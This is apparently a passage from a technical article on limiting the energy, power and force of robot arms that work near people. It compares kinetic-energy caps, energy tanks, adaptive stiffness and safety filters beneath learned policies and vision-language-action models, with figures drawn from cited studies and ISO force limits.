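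The controller also needs an estimate of the outside torque. Califano and colleagues show that if it leaves this term out, a steady outside power P makes the arm's energy settle at P/γ above the cap. With a cap of 0.028 J and γ = 50, an outside power of 1.4 W is enough to make the energy settle at twice the cap. A push of about 10 N supplies that much power to a hand with an effective mass of 5.5 kg. A good estimate of the outside torque removes this error. But when a person resists the arm, the outside power is negative, and the condition lets the motors supply that much more power. An engineer who wants to limit how hard the arm pushes can count outside power only when it is positive.

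Each cycle of the loop has to be short compared with 1/γ. At γ = 50 and 1,000 cycles a second, the condition lets the arm use up about 5% of the remaining gap in each cycle. At 10 cycles a second, a typical rate for a policy, it would let the arm use up about five times the gap before the next check, so the filter belongs in the fast loop with the tank.

### Tests of a cap on total energy

Califano and colleagues tested the filter on a Panda arm with a loop running 1,000 times a second. A soft, lightly damped impedance controller supplied the commands. When the controller's target jumped sideways by 40 cm, the arm's kinetic energy reached 2.3 J without the filter. With a 1 J cap, the filter held the energy down at all four values of γ they tried, from 1 to 50.

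They then tied the hand down with a string and raised the target by 25 cm, which stretched the virtual spring to 50 N and stored 6.25 J in it. Releasing the string imitated a tool slipping off a surface. The arm gained about 1.7 J of kinetic energy without the filter. The filter removed the excess, although at γ = 50 the energy briefly rose above the cap. They attribute this to motors that couldn't follow the torque command quickly enough.

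In another test, they switched off the impedance controller, set the cap to 0.3 J and pushed the arm by hand. The filter reduced the overshoot, and using an estimate of the outside torque reduced it further, but the energy still briefly exceeded the cap because the estimate was poor.

Choosing γ therefore involves a tradeoff. A low value keeps the arm well below the cap in normal operation, but it resists outside pushes only weakly and slows the robot. For example, with a 1 J cap and γ = 1, a resting arm can receive only 1 W. A high value lets the policy act without correction for longer but then requires sudden changes in torque.

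### Capping only the energy toward an expected contact

A cap on total energy counts motion that would never reach the person, such as the hand moving away or the elbow swinging. Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, cap only the energy of the hand's motion toward an expected contact:

K_d = ½·m_d·v_d²

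Here v_d is the hand's speed toward the contact, set to zero when the hand moves away, and m_d is its effective mass in that direction. The barrier becomes K_max − K_d, and the quadratic program works as before.

They had a Panda reach for a target mostly straight ahead, with the expected contact in that direction and a budget of 0.05 J.

| Controller | Peak hand speed (m/s) | Peak energy toward the contact (J) | Peak total energy (J) |
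|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.61 | 0.24 | 1.88 |
| Cap on total energy | 0.14 | under 0.01 | about 0.05 |
| Cap on energy toward the contact | 0.56 | about 0.05 | 1.56 |

The hand's peak speed with the directional cap was four times its peak speed with the total cap and 92% of the unfiltered speed. The total cap left more than 80% of the permitted energy toward the contact unused.

However, the 0.56 m/s includes the hand's motion in all directions. If the effective mass was similar in both runs, reducing the energy toward the contact from 0.24 J to 0.05 J cut the approach speed by more than half. Much of the remaining speed was therefore probably sideways.

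The total energy of 1.56 J is 31 times the budget, which matters if someone stands in an unprotected direction. If all of it went into a person's hand trapped against a table, ISO's model would predict a force of about 480 N, compared with a limit of 140 N. A real impact would transfer less, because some of the energy is in joints that wouldn't contribute to the contact, but the directional cap doesn't guarantee this. The cap also covers only the robot's hand, so its elbow could hit someone without using any of the budget.

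The protected direction determines how much the filter interferes. When Zanella and colleagues repeated the reach with the protected direction at right angles to the motion, the hand reached 0.57 m/s. In a test with a circular path, the filter limited the hand only on the part of each turn where it approached the protected side. But slowing the hand there also changed the timing of its sideways motion, and possibly its path. Making the smallest change in torque doesn't necessarily change the movement least, which is a concern in a crowded workspace.

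In a separate contact test, the arm moved into a soft object with a budget of 0.25 J. The peak force was 13.4 N without the filter and 10.3 N with it, or 23% lower. Each condition had only one trial, and the forces were estimated from the joint sensors. After the peak, about 9 N remained in both trials because the controller kept pressing the arm toward its target. Like an energy tank, either cap lets the arm press steadily, so the robot needs a separate force limit.

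None of these tests used a learned policy. Both papers used conventional impedance controllers, except in the pushing tests, which used no controller. The filter needs only the torque command, so it can work with any policy, but a learned policy might produce sharper or stranger commands than these controllers did.

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts an energy cap beneath a learned policy. The robot took small objects from the palms of 12 people in 360 handovers, and the contact force stayed below 10 N. The cap was 0.30 J for a fixed mass of 0.93 kg, which amounts to a speed limit of 0.80 m/s. If the effective mass were 3 kg, the robot would have almost 1 J at that speed. Mulkana and colleagues say the cap keeps the force under 50 N, but ISO's model predicts about 130 N for a free hand hit by 0.93 kg at 0.80 m/s. The low forces in the handovers probably came from the policy's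 gentle approach, since the median peak force in simulation was already below 10 N before the team added the cap.

### Softening the controller as energy rises

Another method changes the controller itself. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, limit the sum L of the arm's kinetic energy and the energy in its virtual springs. They multiply the controller's normal stiffness by

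r = 1 / (1 + (L/β)^α)

and add a small term that keeps some stiffness near the limit. The energy β is where the softening takes hold, and α sets how sharply it does so. In their simulations the limit was 1.5 J, β was 1 J and α was 10. The factor r is therefore 0.999 at 0.5 J, a half at 1 J and 0.02 at the limit. Extra damping is added when kinetic energy is high, so that an arm that someone pushes away doesn't flail.

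This method counts energy in the virtual springs, so it also responds when the arm presses without moving, which a kinetic-energy cap doesn't. However, the arm recovers more slowly. In a simulated arm of the TALOS humanoid, the joints took 3.21 s to settle after a sudden change of target, compared with 2.09 s for fixed stiffness. The team also pushed the real robot's arm at the shoulder, with a limit of 0.15 J. The energy reached 0.17 J with fixed stiffness and stayed under the limit with adaptive stiffness, but the arm took 4.30 s to return with adaptive stiffness, compared with 1.52 s with fixed stiffness.

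Saqib and colleagues prove that the controller is stable, but not that energy stays under the limit, and a strong enough push can exceed it. The result also depends on tuning, since on the real robot they used a gentler setting, with α = 3 and β = 0.13 J, which left r at about 0.4 at the limit. The proof assumes a fixed target, while a learned policy moves its target many times a second. The controller can lower stiffness as fast as necessary, but raising it quickly would add energy. Under the strict rule, a motionless joint could never stiffen again, so in practice the controller raises stiffness in small steps that the proof doesn't fully cover.

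### A tank that acts as a cap

The refillable tank from the previous section can enforce the cap without an inertia model. In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, the controller adds up the work exchanged between the motors and the arm and infers the kinetic energy from the total. The controller deducts energy from the tank when someone pushes the arm and adds to its energy, and returns energy to the tank when a collision slows the arm. If the tank is already at its minimum, a damper removes any energy the person adds.

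The controller changes the cap by changing the tank's minimum level. In a simulation where the tank started with 5.0 J, a minimum of 3.4 J left 1.6 J available when the chest was the nearest body part, and a minimum of 2.5 J left 2.5 J when the shoulders were nearest. Raising the cap this way is easy, but lowering it is harder because the arm may already have more energy than the new cap allows. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi leave a proof for the moment of switching to future work.

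The simulated arm stayed within its energy caps while moving faster than the speed limits calculated with ISO's method, which were 0.29 m/s for the chest and 0.37 m/s for the shoulders. This doesn't show that an energy cap is less restrictive than a speed limit, because the energy caps match ISO's doubled force limits for transient contact, such as 280 N for the chest, while the speed limits match the undoubled ones. With 140 N for the chest, the energy cap would be 0.39 J instead of 1.6 J. Late in the motion, the energy cap slowed the hand below the speed limit because movement elsewhere in the arm had used up the allowed energy.

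A tank needs no inertia model, but its errors accumulate because it keeps a running total of energy. If the controller underestimates the motors' power by 0.1 W for ten seconds, the arm may have 1 J more than the tank accounts for. A brief sensor error doesn't last in a barrier filter, which recalculates the energy from the current speed in every cycle. The tank also needs an estimate of outside forces, which was poor in the Panda tests.

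### Why power needs its own limit

A tank can release its energy quickly, so engineers can add the valve mentioned in the previous section to limit power. *Valve-based Virtual Energy Tanks* (Shahriari, Johannsmeier and Haddadin, 2018) introduced tanks with valves that could enforce such a limit, and Zhang and colleagues also limit the flow out of their tank. The controller in *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (2023) scales its commands by the ratio of permitted to requested power, like the scaling layer in the first section.

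*A Novel Safety-Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions* (Michel, Saveriano and Lee, 2024) shows the effect of adding a power limit to an energy tank. A robot pressed down on a surface with 10 N and then slid off the edge. Without a tank, it accelerated until it hit the table below. With 0.5 J available and a limit of 0.6 W, the controller began reducing the force once the hand moved faster than 0.06 m/s, and the robot came to a smooth stop when the energy ran out. A tank without the power limit would have let the robot use the same 0.5 J as fast as its motors could deliver it.

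A moving arm already carries the energy it delivers in an impact, so limiting motor power doesn't limit the power of the impact. A robot near people may need both the valve, which slows the build-up of energy before contact and the pushing afterwards, and the kinetic-energy cap, which limits the impact itself.

Holding both limits tightly is difficult. Michel and colleagues also used their tank to cap kinetic energy at 0.5 J, by recalculating the power limit P_max in each cycle:

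P_max = (K_max − K) / Δt

where Δt is the length of a cycle. Their loop ran 500 times a second, so an arm at rest could receive 0.5 × 500 = 250 W, which is hardly a power limit at all. The kinetic energy stayed under its cap, but the power briefly exceeded the changing limit because their barrier functions assume a fixed one. The 2026 review by Zanella and colleagues concludes that this design can tightly hold an upper bound on energy or on power, but not both at once.

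While the arm speeds up, a controller can avoid the conflict by applying the smaller of the fixed power limit and the power that the energy cap allows. The limits can still conflict when the arm has to lose energy. Suppose a camera detects a head nearby and the cap drops from 1 J to 0.028 J. If the power limit also restricts braking to 5 W, the arm needs almost 0.2 s to comply and exceeds the cap throughout. Allowing stronger braking solves this but makes the stop more abrupt. A tight power limit also slows ordinary work. At 0.6 W, bringing the 3 kg hand to 1 m/s takes 2.5 s.

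### Choosing a limit

For a robot with torque control and a learned policy, the total kinetic-energy cap is the best default. In an unfamiliar scene, nobody can predict which way the arm will move or where a person will be, and the total cap applies in every direction. Zanella and colleagues also recommend it when the contact direction is unknown. At a bench where the layout keeps heads out of reach but a hand could be trapped, ISO's 140 N limit gives a cap of about 0.13 J. For contacts with a small area, the pressure limit would lower this cap.

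A directional cap makes sense where a total cap would make the robot too slow and a reliable system tracks the person, as in a handover. Adding it to a total cap is safer than replacing the total cap with it. A strict cap would then apply toward the hand that is about to take the object, with a looser total cap for everything else. Zanella and colleagues have not yet studied several limits at once. But braking the whole arm hard enough satisfies both caps, so they should conflict only when the motors can't brake that hard.

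A tank-based cap is worth considering when the manufacturer doesn't supply a reliable inertia model but the torque and force measurements are good. Adaptive stiffness suits a robot whose policy sets position targets and whose main hazard is pressing against people, if slow recovery is acceptable. A power valve is most useful when the controller stores a lot of energy that a slip could release, as in polishing or inserting parts.

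Many industrial arms accept only position or speed commands, which rules out direct torque corrections. On these arms, an engineer can scale the commanded speed, as Mulkana and colleagues did, but should use the arm's worst-case effective mass.

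## Joining a learned policy to a runtime limit

An energy tank or a kinetic-energy cap works beneath any policy, but it may prevent the robot from completing its task. If a policy has learned to open a stuck drawer with a hard tug, and the controller cuts the power of every tug, the drawer may stay shut. An engineer can put the limit beneath a finished policy, train the policy to rarely reach the limit, or do both. Only the runtime limit gives a guarantee, but training affects how well the robot works within it.

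### Four versions of a maze robot

Zhang and colleagues compared these options on a task in which a robot arm without a camera pushes a tool through a maze, finding its way by feeling the walls. At each step, the policy moves the hand's target by up to 3 cm along each horizontal axis and sets the stiffness of the controller's virtual spring between 300 and 1,000 N/m. All four versions of the policy trained with a force limit of 40 N, but they differed in how they handled energy.

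| Version | Energy limits in training | Filter on the finished robot |
|---|---|---|
| Passivity-agnostic | No | No |
| Passivity-filtered | No | Yes |
| Passivity-aware | Yes | No |
| Passivity-ensured | Yes | Yes |

An energy tank limits the total energy the virtual spring can deliver, and a flow limit caps the spring's power. During training, exceeding either limit ends the episode. After training, the filter reduces the robot's torque when the flow is too high and stops the policy from stiffening the spring when the tank is empty. Stopping the stiffening is less strict than cutting the torque to zero, because the policy can still move the spring's target, which stretches the spring and lets the motors do more work.

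The team tried tanks of 4 to 10 J and flow limits of 0.3 to 0.7 W, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Tighter limits generally led to more violations and fewer completed mazes, although policies with a 10 J tank did better than those with no energy limit. The flow limit eliminated force violations during training but hindered learning more than the tank did, because the policy couldn't change stiffness quickly enough to explore.

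They then tested the trained policies in simulation for 100 episodes on each of three seeds, applying only the limits each policy had trained with.

| Energy limits in training | Mazes completed | Force violations | Tank violations | Flow violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | not checked | not checked |
| 8 J tank | 99.3% | 2 | 0 | not checked |
| 4 J tank | 91.3% | 0 | 26 | not checked |
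| 8 J tank, 0.7 W flow | 62% | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The policy with no energy limits has a perfect score here partly because nobody checked its energy. When Zhang and colleagues applied a 6 J tank and a 0.5 W flow limit to all the policies, this one consistently broke the flow limit. With the filter on, no policy broke an energy limit, and the only remaining violations were two force violations by the policy trained with an 8 J tank.

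The filter alone was enough to get the policy trained without energy limits through the simulated maze every time. Training with limits mainly reduced energy use. The policy trained without them drained the tank fastest, while the one trained with an 8 J tank finished about as quickly and used less energy. The 4 J policy used the least energy but took longer. These savings didn't affect whether the robot finished this maze, but they could in a longer one.

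None of these limits was based on what a person can tolerate. Releasing 6 J at once would accelerate a 3 kg hand to 2 m/s.

On a real Panda arm, each of the four policies had three trials with the filter running. The three policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine trials. The policy without energy training failed once, when it pressed too hard at a turn. This is very weak evidence for energy training, because if all four policies were equally likely to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that a single failure came from this one. The paper describes the behaviour in the failed trial as non-passive in a caption, but states in the text that the filter kept the robot passive. If the text is right, this is another case of a passive robot pressing too hard.

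### What a filter can hide during training

Zhang and colleagues left the filter off during training because it would have masked violations of the limit. If a policy commands 40 W and the filter cuts this to 10 W, the reward is the same as if the policy had commanded 10 W, so training does not favor the smaller command.

A tank also complicates learning, because the same command has different effects when the tank is full and when it is nearly empty. The maze policy's inputs are the measured forces and the hand's position, but not the tank level, so the algorithm could attribute a failure to a command when an empty tank caused it.

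The maze study doesn't test this argument, because none of its four versions trained with the filter on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tests it on a small drone with limits on position, speed and tilt instead of energy. In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight for a maximum score of 250. Some policies trained with a filter and lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction it made. Others trained without a filter, some of them with a penalty for breaking a limit.

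| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, small penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, penalty ten times larger | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |

The fall from 214 to 31 shows that masking occurs, since that policy could hardly fly the course without its filter. A larger penalty for corrections fixed this with a loss of about three points, because it gave the learning algorithm information that the filter would otherwise hide. The policy trained with the larger penalty still broke limits when the team removed the filter, so a correction penalty cannot replace the filter.

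With the filter on, the best scores in the table's last three rows are within a few points of each other, and each varied by about 14 points. So Zhang and colleagues' approach, which makes violations visible in training and adds the filter later, probably loses little performance. The better reason to train behind a filter is to prevent violations during training, which the last column reports. Breaking limits in 67% of training steps is acceptable for a simulated drone but not for an arm that learns on real hardware.

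*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind a filter need not reduce the final reward. The proof assumes an ideal filter that passes every safe command unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. A policy that is already safe behaves the same with or without this filter, so the best safe policy is still available to the learning algorithm. Any other policy becomes safe once filtered, so it can't score higher than the best safe one. If training finds the best policy in the filtered environment, that policy is also the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on afterwards. In two simulated driving tasks, policies trained behind approximate filters matched or exceeded the reward of policies trained without one.

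The proof is compatible with the masking argument because it concerns reward with the filter on. It allows a policy that always commands 40 W, which the filter always cuts to 10 W. Such a policy would keep the arm constantly at its limit, so an error in the payload or a sensor would immediately put the arm over it.

The proof also assumes that the filter's response depends only on the current state and command. An energy tank whose level the policy can't observe breaks this assumption, but adding the level to the policy's inputs would restore it. A kinetic-energy cap fits the assumption better because it depends only on the arm's current position and speed. However, a control barrier function starts correcting before the arm reaches the cap, so it alters some safe commands that the ideal filter would leave unchanged.

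Two newer systems also train their policies behind a filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of the field without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. The policies used the same filter in training and in play, and won more often than policies from eight other safe-learning methods. *FAITH* (2026) trains its task policy through a filter, with no safety term in the reward. But both filters are learned, so in an unfamiliar situation they can fail for the same reasons as the policies.

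If an engineer can retrain the arm's policy, the evidence favours training with the runtime limit on, penalising corrections and including the tank level in the policy's inputs. If the cap will change with the nearest body part, it should also vary during training. Otherwise the policy will run under a cap it wasn't trained with whenever someone comes close.

### Smoother commands under the same tank

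*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* keeps its energy tank active during training. The tank does not completely hide violations of the power limit from the learning algorithm, because exceeding the limit reduces the reward and can end the episode.

The study compares two kinds of policy with the same energy tank. One, a step-wise policy, outputs a new hand velocity at every step. The other uses movement primitives, which build a whole path by adding a few smooth, bell-shaped curves, and it adjusts how much each curve contributes. Both trained in straight simulated corridors, then had to slide a tool through a real maze about a metre long, with bends and changes in height.

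The policy with movement primitives succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 60% for the step-wise policy. Its near-peak force (the 95th percentile) was 8.5 N, compared with 11.2 N. The step-wise policy covered slightly more of the route in a fixed time (76%, compared with 70%), but its path was more erratic. The researchers say that frequent interventions by the tank made its movement hesitant. This tank also loses energy when the robot brakes, so every unnecessary start and stop drains it twice.

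Despite the tank, measured power exceeded the limit 2.3% of the time with movement primitives and 3.1% of the time with step-wise commands, probably because the tank scales the power of the command, while the measurement uses the force at the wrist. When a moving arm hits a wall, that force also reflects the energy the arm already had.

### When commands arrive late

Retraining is harder for vision-language-action models (VLAs) because they are large and usually learn without a reward, so engineers usually have to add the limit beneath a finished model.

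VLAs are also slow, so a command can be out of date by the time the robot touches something. A filter can make this worse. Suppose a VLA sends a plan that moves the hand's target at 1 m/s for 0.4 s, and the filter holds the hand to 0.5 m/s. By the end of the plan, the target is 20 cm ahead of the hand. With a stiffness of 300 N/m, the virtual spring then pulls with 60 N and stores 6 J. The controller must therefore also limit how far the target can get ahead of the hand, or discard the rest of the plan.

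Cao and colleagues avoid direct motion commands in PaCo-VLA, the system from the section on energy tanks in which a VLA proposes the arm's simulated mass, damping and stiffness. The VLA also identifies the object and the stage of the task. A layer they call a shield checks each proposal 250 times a second:

1. A gate rejects any proposal that contains invalid numbers, is more than 0.3 s old or doesn't match the current scene. The controller then softens the arm, adds damping and pauses the task.
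2. Range limits clip each value. Stiffness, for example, can't exceed 2,000 N/m.
3. A passivity margin requires enough damping to absorb the energy that an increase in simulated mass would add.
4. An energy tank pays for increases in mass and stiffness. If it can cover only half of a proposed change, the arm makes half the change.
5. A force governor runs alongside the other checks. It slows the arm if the sideways force exceeds 15 N and stops it above 25 N, whatever the VLA proposes.

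The passivity margin follows from the kinetic energy of the simulated mass, ½Mv². If M rises by ΔM over a time Δt, this adds energy at a rate of ½(ΔM/Δt)v², while damping D removes it at a rate of Dv². Damping removes energy at least as fast as the rising mass adds it if 2D is at least ΔM/Δt, and Cao and colleagues require a little more than that. If the VLA proposes a jump from 1 kg to 10 kg, the shield first raises the damping, then reduces the jump to what the damping can offset. One cycle lasts 4 milliseconds, so even at the maximum damping of 500 N·s/m, the mass can rise by only about 4 kg per cycle.

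Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial proposals to test the shield. Without correction, 50.5% of them broke the passivity margin, and none did after the shield corrected them. This confirms that the calculation works as intended, but it doesn't test contact, because the shield enforces the same inequality that the test checks. The proof behind the shield also assumes that speed and displacement stay within preset bounds.

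The simulated insertions are a harder test. PaCo-VLA completed 31.8% of its 192 attempts, the most of the six controllers. It also had the lowest safety rate, 95.3%, because of the nine force or torque violations described earlier. A conventional energy-tank controller completed 26.0% and had one unsafe trial. None of the six controllers violated passivity, so passivity didn't distinguish the safer ones from the others.

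In another simulated test, Cao and colleagues replaced the VLA's output with random proposals, which is roughly what a policy might produce in a scene it can't interpret. With the shield still on, only 79.2% of 144 trials stayed within the limits. The passivity proof covers random proposals, so the other 30 trials presumably broke force or torque limits too.

A force governor can't fully prevent such violations, because it reacts to force that it has already measured. ISO lists the stiffness of a person's hand as 75 N/mm. If contact doesn't slow the robot, an arm moving at 0.1 m/s compresses the hand by 0.4 mm in one 4-millisecond cycle, so the force reaches 30 N before the next check, above the 25 N limit. None of PaCo-VLA's checks caps the arm's real kinetic energy before contact.

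On a real arm, PaCo-VLA inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 18 for the energy-tank controller and 11 for a controller with the same kind of shield but no VLA. No trial exceeded a force limit. Thirty trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 10%, so the result doesn't contradict the 4.7% in simulation. With a larger plug for charging electric cars, PaCo-VLA succeeded in 17 of 30 trials, compared with 4 of 30 for π0.5, a VLA that outputs motion directly.

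Cao and colleagues also added a safety filter to VLAs that output motion directly. For π0.5, the filter raised the share of safe simulated trials from 87.5% to 95.8%, and the success rate stayed at 26.4%. For OpenVLA, the model inside PaCo-VLA, the share of safe trials rose from 73.1% to 82.7% over 1,200 trials, but the robot almost never completed the task. When the same model proposed stiffness and damping instead of motion, every trial was safe and 24.1% succeeded. A filter can make a trained model safer without making it better at the task, and changing what the model controls can help more than filtering its output.

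### Letting a model choose the stiffness

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing VLA for motion, which sends new targets about three times a second. A separate vision-language model sets the arm's stiffness and damping about once a second, based on the scene. Beneath both, a loop running 1,000 times a second multiplies the stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, lowering it when the measured force is too high.

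The simulated tests covered three VLAs on eight tasks, such as inserting a peg or closing a drawer, and any trial in which the force exceeded 30 N three times in a row was stopped. The adaptor raised average success from 9.86% to 17.29%. Both figures are low partly because a robot that finished the task by pushing too hard still failed. In real-robot tests of pushing a 3 kg box and wiping a whiteboard, the forces stayed within the limit.

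Unlike PaCo-VLA, the adaptor has no tank and no proof of passivity, so nothing accounts for the energy that rising stiffness adds. Suppose an obstacle holds the hand 10 cm short of its target and the fast loop has cut the stiffness from 1,000 to 200 N/m. The virtual spring pushes with 20 N and holds 1 J. Because 20 N is below the threshold, the loop could restore the full stiffness, which would raise the force to 100 N and the stored energy to 5 J. The loop would soften the arm again only after measuring the higher force, and by then the arm would already have pushed harder against the obstacle.

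Geiger, Asfour and colleagues, in *Diffusion-Based Impedance Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks*, restrict the learned model more tightly. It can only reduce stiffness from a baseline set by the engineer, so the arm can never be stiffer than that baseline, whatever the model outputs. They say that passivity holds while stiffness falls but not, in general, while it returns to the baseline, and suggest adding an existing passivity method for that case. Even with this restriction, their robot inserted round, square and star-shaped pegs in all 30 trials of each, although the model had never trained on the task. With stiffness fixed at the baseline, it inserted the square peg in 4 of 30 trials and never inserted the star-shaped peg.

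### Signs of a bad fit

Stalling is the easiest sign to mistake for safety. In Zhang and colleagues' maze tests, the three policies trained with both a tank and a flow limit failed in 114 of 300 episodes, but only seven of those failures involved a violation. In the other 107, the robot probably got stuck or ran out of time. Results also varied so much between seeds that one of the three policies must have succeeded in fewer than 10% of its episodes. Anyone training with tight limits should therefore train several policies and test each one.

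A stalled arm can also be dangerous. When Geiger and colleagues ran their robot at a fixed stiffness of 800 N/m, it stopped at an obstacle while its target kept moving. The virtual spring stretched until the hand broke free and accelerated to the robot's speed limit of 0.24 m/s. They measured forces of up to 15 N. At that stiffness, a 15 N force stores about 0.14 J in the spring, enough to accelerate a 3 kg hand to 0.3 m/s.

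An engineer can detect constant intervention by logging how often the filter changes a command and by how much. Occasional large corrections may mean that the filter is catching rare mistakes. Corrections in most cycles of ordinary work mean that the policy and the limit don't match, and that tests of the policy without the filter are a poor guide to the robot's actual behaviour. Rapid switching between the policy's command and the filter's correction is a related problem. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how fast the motor commands changed on the simulated drone. The measure fell from 16.4 for policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty to 3.8 for those trained behind the filter with the larger correction penalty.

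If an energy tank empties in the middle of a familiar task, either the tank is too small or the policy wastes energy. The policy trained with a 4 J tank still emptied that same tank in 26 of 300 test episodes. Measuring the task energy again, in simulation or with nobody within the robot's reach, shows how much the policy needs. If the tank empties only in unfamiliar scenes, that is a useful warning, which would be lost if a program automatically refilled the tank to finish the job.

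Raising the limit is a reasonable fix for all of these problems if the limit was based on the energy the task needs and a separate cap protects people. If it was based on what a hand or face can tolerate, the policy has to change instead, through retraining, smoother commands or a slower task.

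## Judging what each safeguard promises in a new situation

A policy and a runtime limit that work well together in testing will eventually meet an untested situation. To judge what protection remains, an engineer can identify what changed, find the assumption it breaks, and work out what still holds. For a runtime limit, that last step means checking both enforcement and the value itself, because the controller may keep enforcing a limit that is no longer right.

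Suppose an engineer caps a workbench robot's kinetic energy at 0.13 J because the arm could trap a hand but can't reach a head. Then a technician kneels to look for a dropped screw, with their face between the arm and the bench frame. The cap is calculated from the arm's speed and inertia, which haven't changed, so the arm stays below it. But ISO's model predicts that this much energy produces 140 N on a clamped face, more than twice the 65 N limit.

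### Five safeguards and six changes

An effort penalty and a training constraint depend on the new situation being similar enough to training for the policy's learned behavior to carry over. An energy tank depends on the controller measuring torque and joint angle correctly and running on time. A kinetic-energy cap needs accurate values for speed and inertia, and motors strong enough to brake the arm. To limit force, the controller can either clamp the torque it sends to the motors, which requires little sensing, or stop the arm when the measured contact force is too high, which requires a good measurement and a quick reaction.

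The table's penalty and constraint columns show only what an engineer might reasonably expect, since neither safeguard guarantees anything outside training. The other three columns show what the controller still bounds.

| Change | Effort penalty | Training constraint | Energy tank | Kinetic-energy cap | Force limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person where none appeared in training | No learned reason to slow down | Covers only hazards that were in training | Bounds the motors' work | Bounds the robot's energy, but not the person's | Bounds steady pressing, but not the impact |
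| Unknown payload | May carry over within the range of masses in training | Same | Bounds the motors' work | Real energy can exceed the cap | Measured force is wrong by the payload's weight |
| Outside push | Depends on the pushes in training | Same | May not count the energy of the push | Energy can exceed the cap during the push | Bounds the motors' force, but not the arm's momentum |
| Sensor or timing fault | Policy acts on false readings | Same | May stop draining | May stop correcting | A torque clamp can survive a joint-sensor fault |
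| Unfamiliar surface | May carry over if training varied the ground | Mostly held in one simulated test | Bounds the motors' work | Bounds the arm's energy | Bounds steady pressing |
| Unfamiliar instruction | Nothing to rely on | Few violations in one simulated test | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

### How well learned limits hold

Policies can break limits that their training data never broke, even in familiar settings. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) sets limits on position and speed at the highest and lowest values in a set of demonstrations, so every demonstration satisfies them. After further training on these demonstrations, the vision-language-action model π0.5 stayed within the position limits in 51% of steps and within both kinds of limit in 48%. For a second model, the figures were 23% and 20%. Many of the violations may have been small, because the limits leave no margin beyond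 the demonstrated values.

Those models learned by imitation, without a constraint, but two studies outside robotics examined constrained policies under changed conditions. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight kinds of safe-learning policy to manage diabetes in simulated patients. Policies that met their constraints in training often broke safety requirements with patients they hadn't seen. A filter that blocked unsafe actions at run time increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13–14% for strong policies, including ones trained with Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimization.

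*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) compares controllers on data unlike their training data. When the safety limit was strict, a controller trained with constrained reinforcement learning broke it more often than an ordinary learned controller. A design with a hard limit never broke it. According to the paper, the constrained controller broke the limit because constrained learning controls an average over the training conditions, and the test conditions were very different. This explanation also applies to robot arms, though the measured violation rates don't.

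### A person where none appeared in training

A policy trained in an empty work cell has never lost reward for hitting anyone. An effort penalty may have made its movements gentle, but the policy hasn't learned to slow down when a person appears, and the unfamiliar camera image may change its commands unpredictably.

A training constraint has the same gap if the hazard was missing from training. *SafeVLA* (2025) trained a VLA in simulated homes with constraints on collisions and other dangerous interactions, using the Lagrangian method. In an object-finding task, the VLA averaged 1.85 violations per episode and succeeded 87% of the time. Training with the same method in single rooms without the deliberately placed hazards raised the average to 5.01 violations and lowered the success rate to 65%.

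The three runtime limits keep working because none needs to recognise a person, but they can't limit the person's own speed. In their 2026 review, Zanella and colleagues ask what a stationary robot could do to remain "safe" if someone ran into it. If a head moving at 0.5 m/s hits a motionless arm with an effective mass of 5.545 kg, ISO's model predicts a force of about 210 N, more than three times the limit for the face. Padding and workspace layout have to deal with that case.

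Of the runtime limits, a directional cap is the most likely to fail when a person appears unexpectedly, because it limits only the energy of motion toward an expected contact. Zanella and colleagues fixed the protected direction in advance in their tests and left errors in estimating it to future work. If the robot's hand moves straight at a person who is 60° away from the protected direction, only half its speed counts toward the cap. The hand can then carry four times the intended energy, assuming the same effective mass in both directions. At 90°, the cap doesn't limit motion toward the person at all.

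### An unknown payload

Suppose the robot picks up a 3 kg object and nobody has entered its mass. ISO's method adds the whole payload to the robot's effective mass, which rises from 5.545 to 8.545 kg. At any given speed, the kinetic energy is 54% higher than the controller calculates. At the 0.15 m/s permitted for a face that can recoil, it is 0.098 J instead of 0.064 J.

The peak force rises less than the energy. In the spring model, force at a given speed is proportional to

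√(mR·mH / (mR + mH))

where mR is the robot's effective mass and mH is the 4.4 kg of the head. With the extra 3 kg, the predicted force is 9% higher, or about 71 N instead of 65 N, because some of the added energy goes into pushing the head away. If the head is clamped, the force is proportional to √mR. At the 0.10 m/s permitted for that case, it rises by 24%, to about 81 N.

A kinetic-energy cap permits this excess without warning because it uses the same wrong mass. Even a careful engineer may not have exact figures. Zanella and colleagues list variable payloads, friction and flexibility in the arm among the reasons that inertia models can be uncertain. The simplest remedy is to assume the heaviest permitted load at all times. In this example, that removes the error and lowers the speed limit for a clamped face only modestly, from 0.10 to 0.08 m/s.

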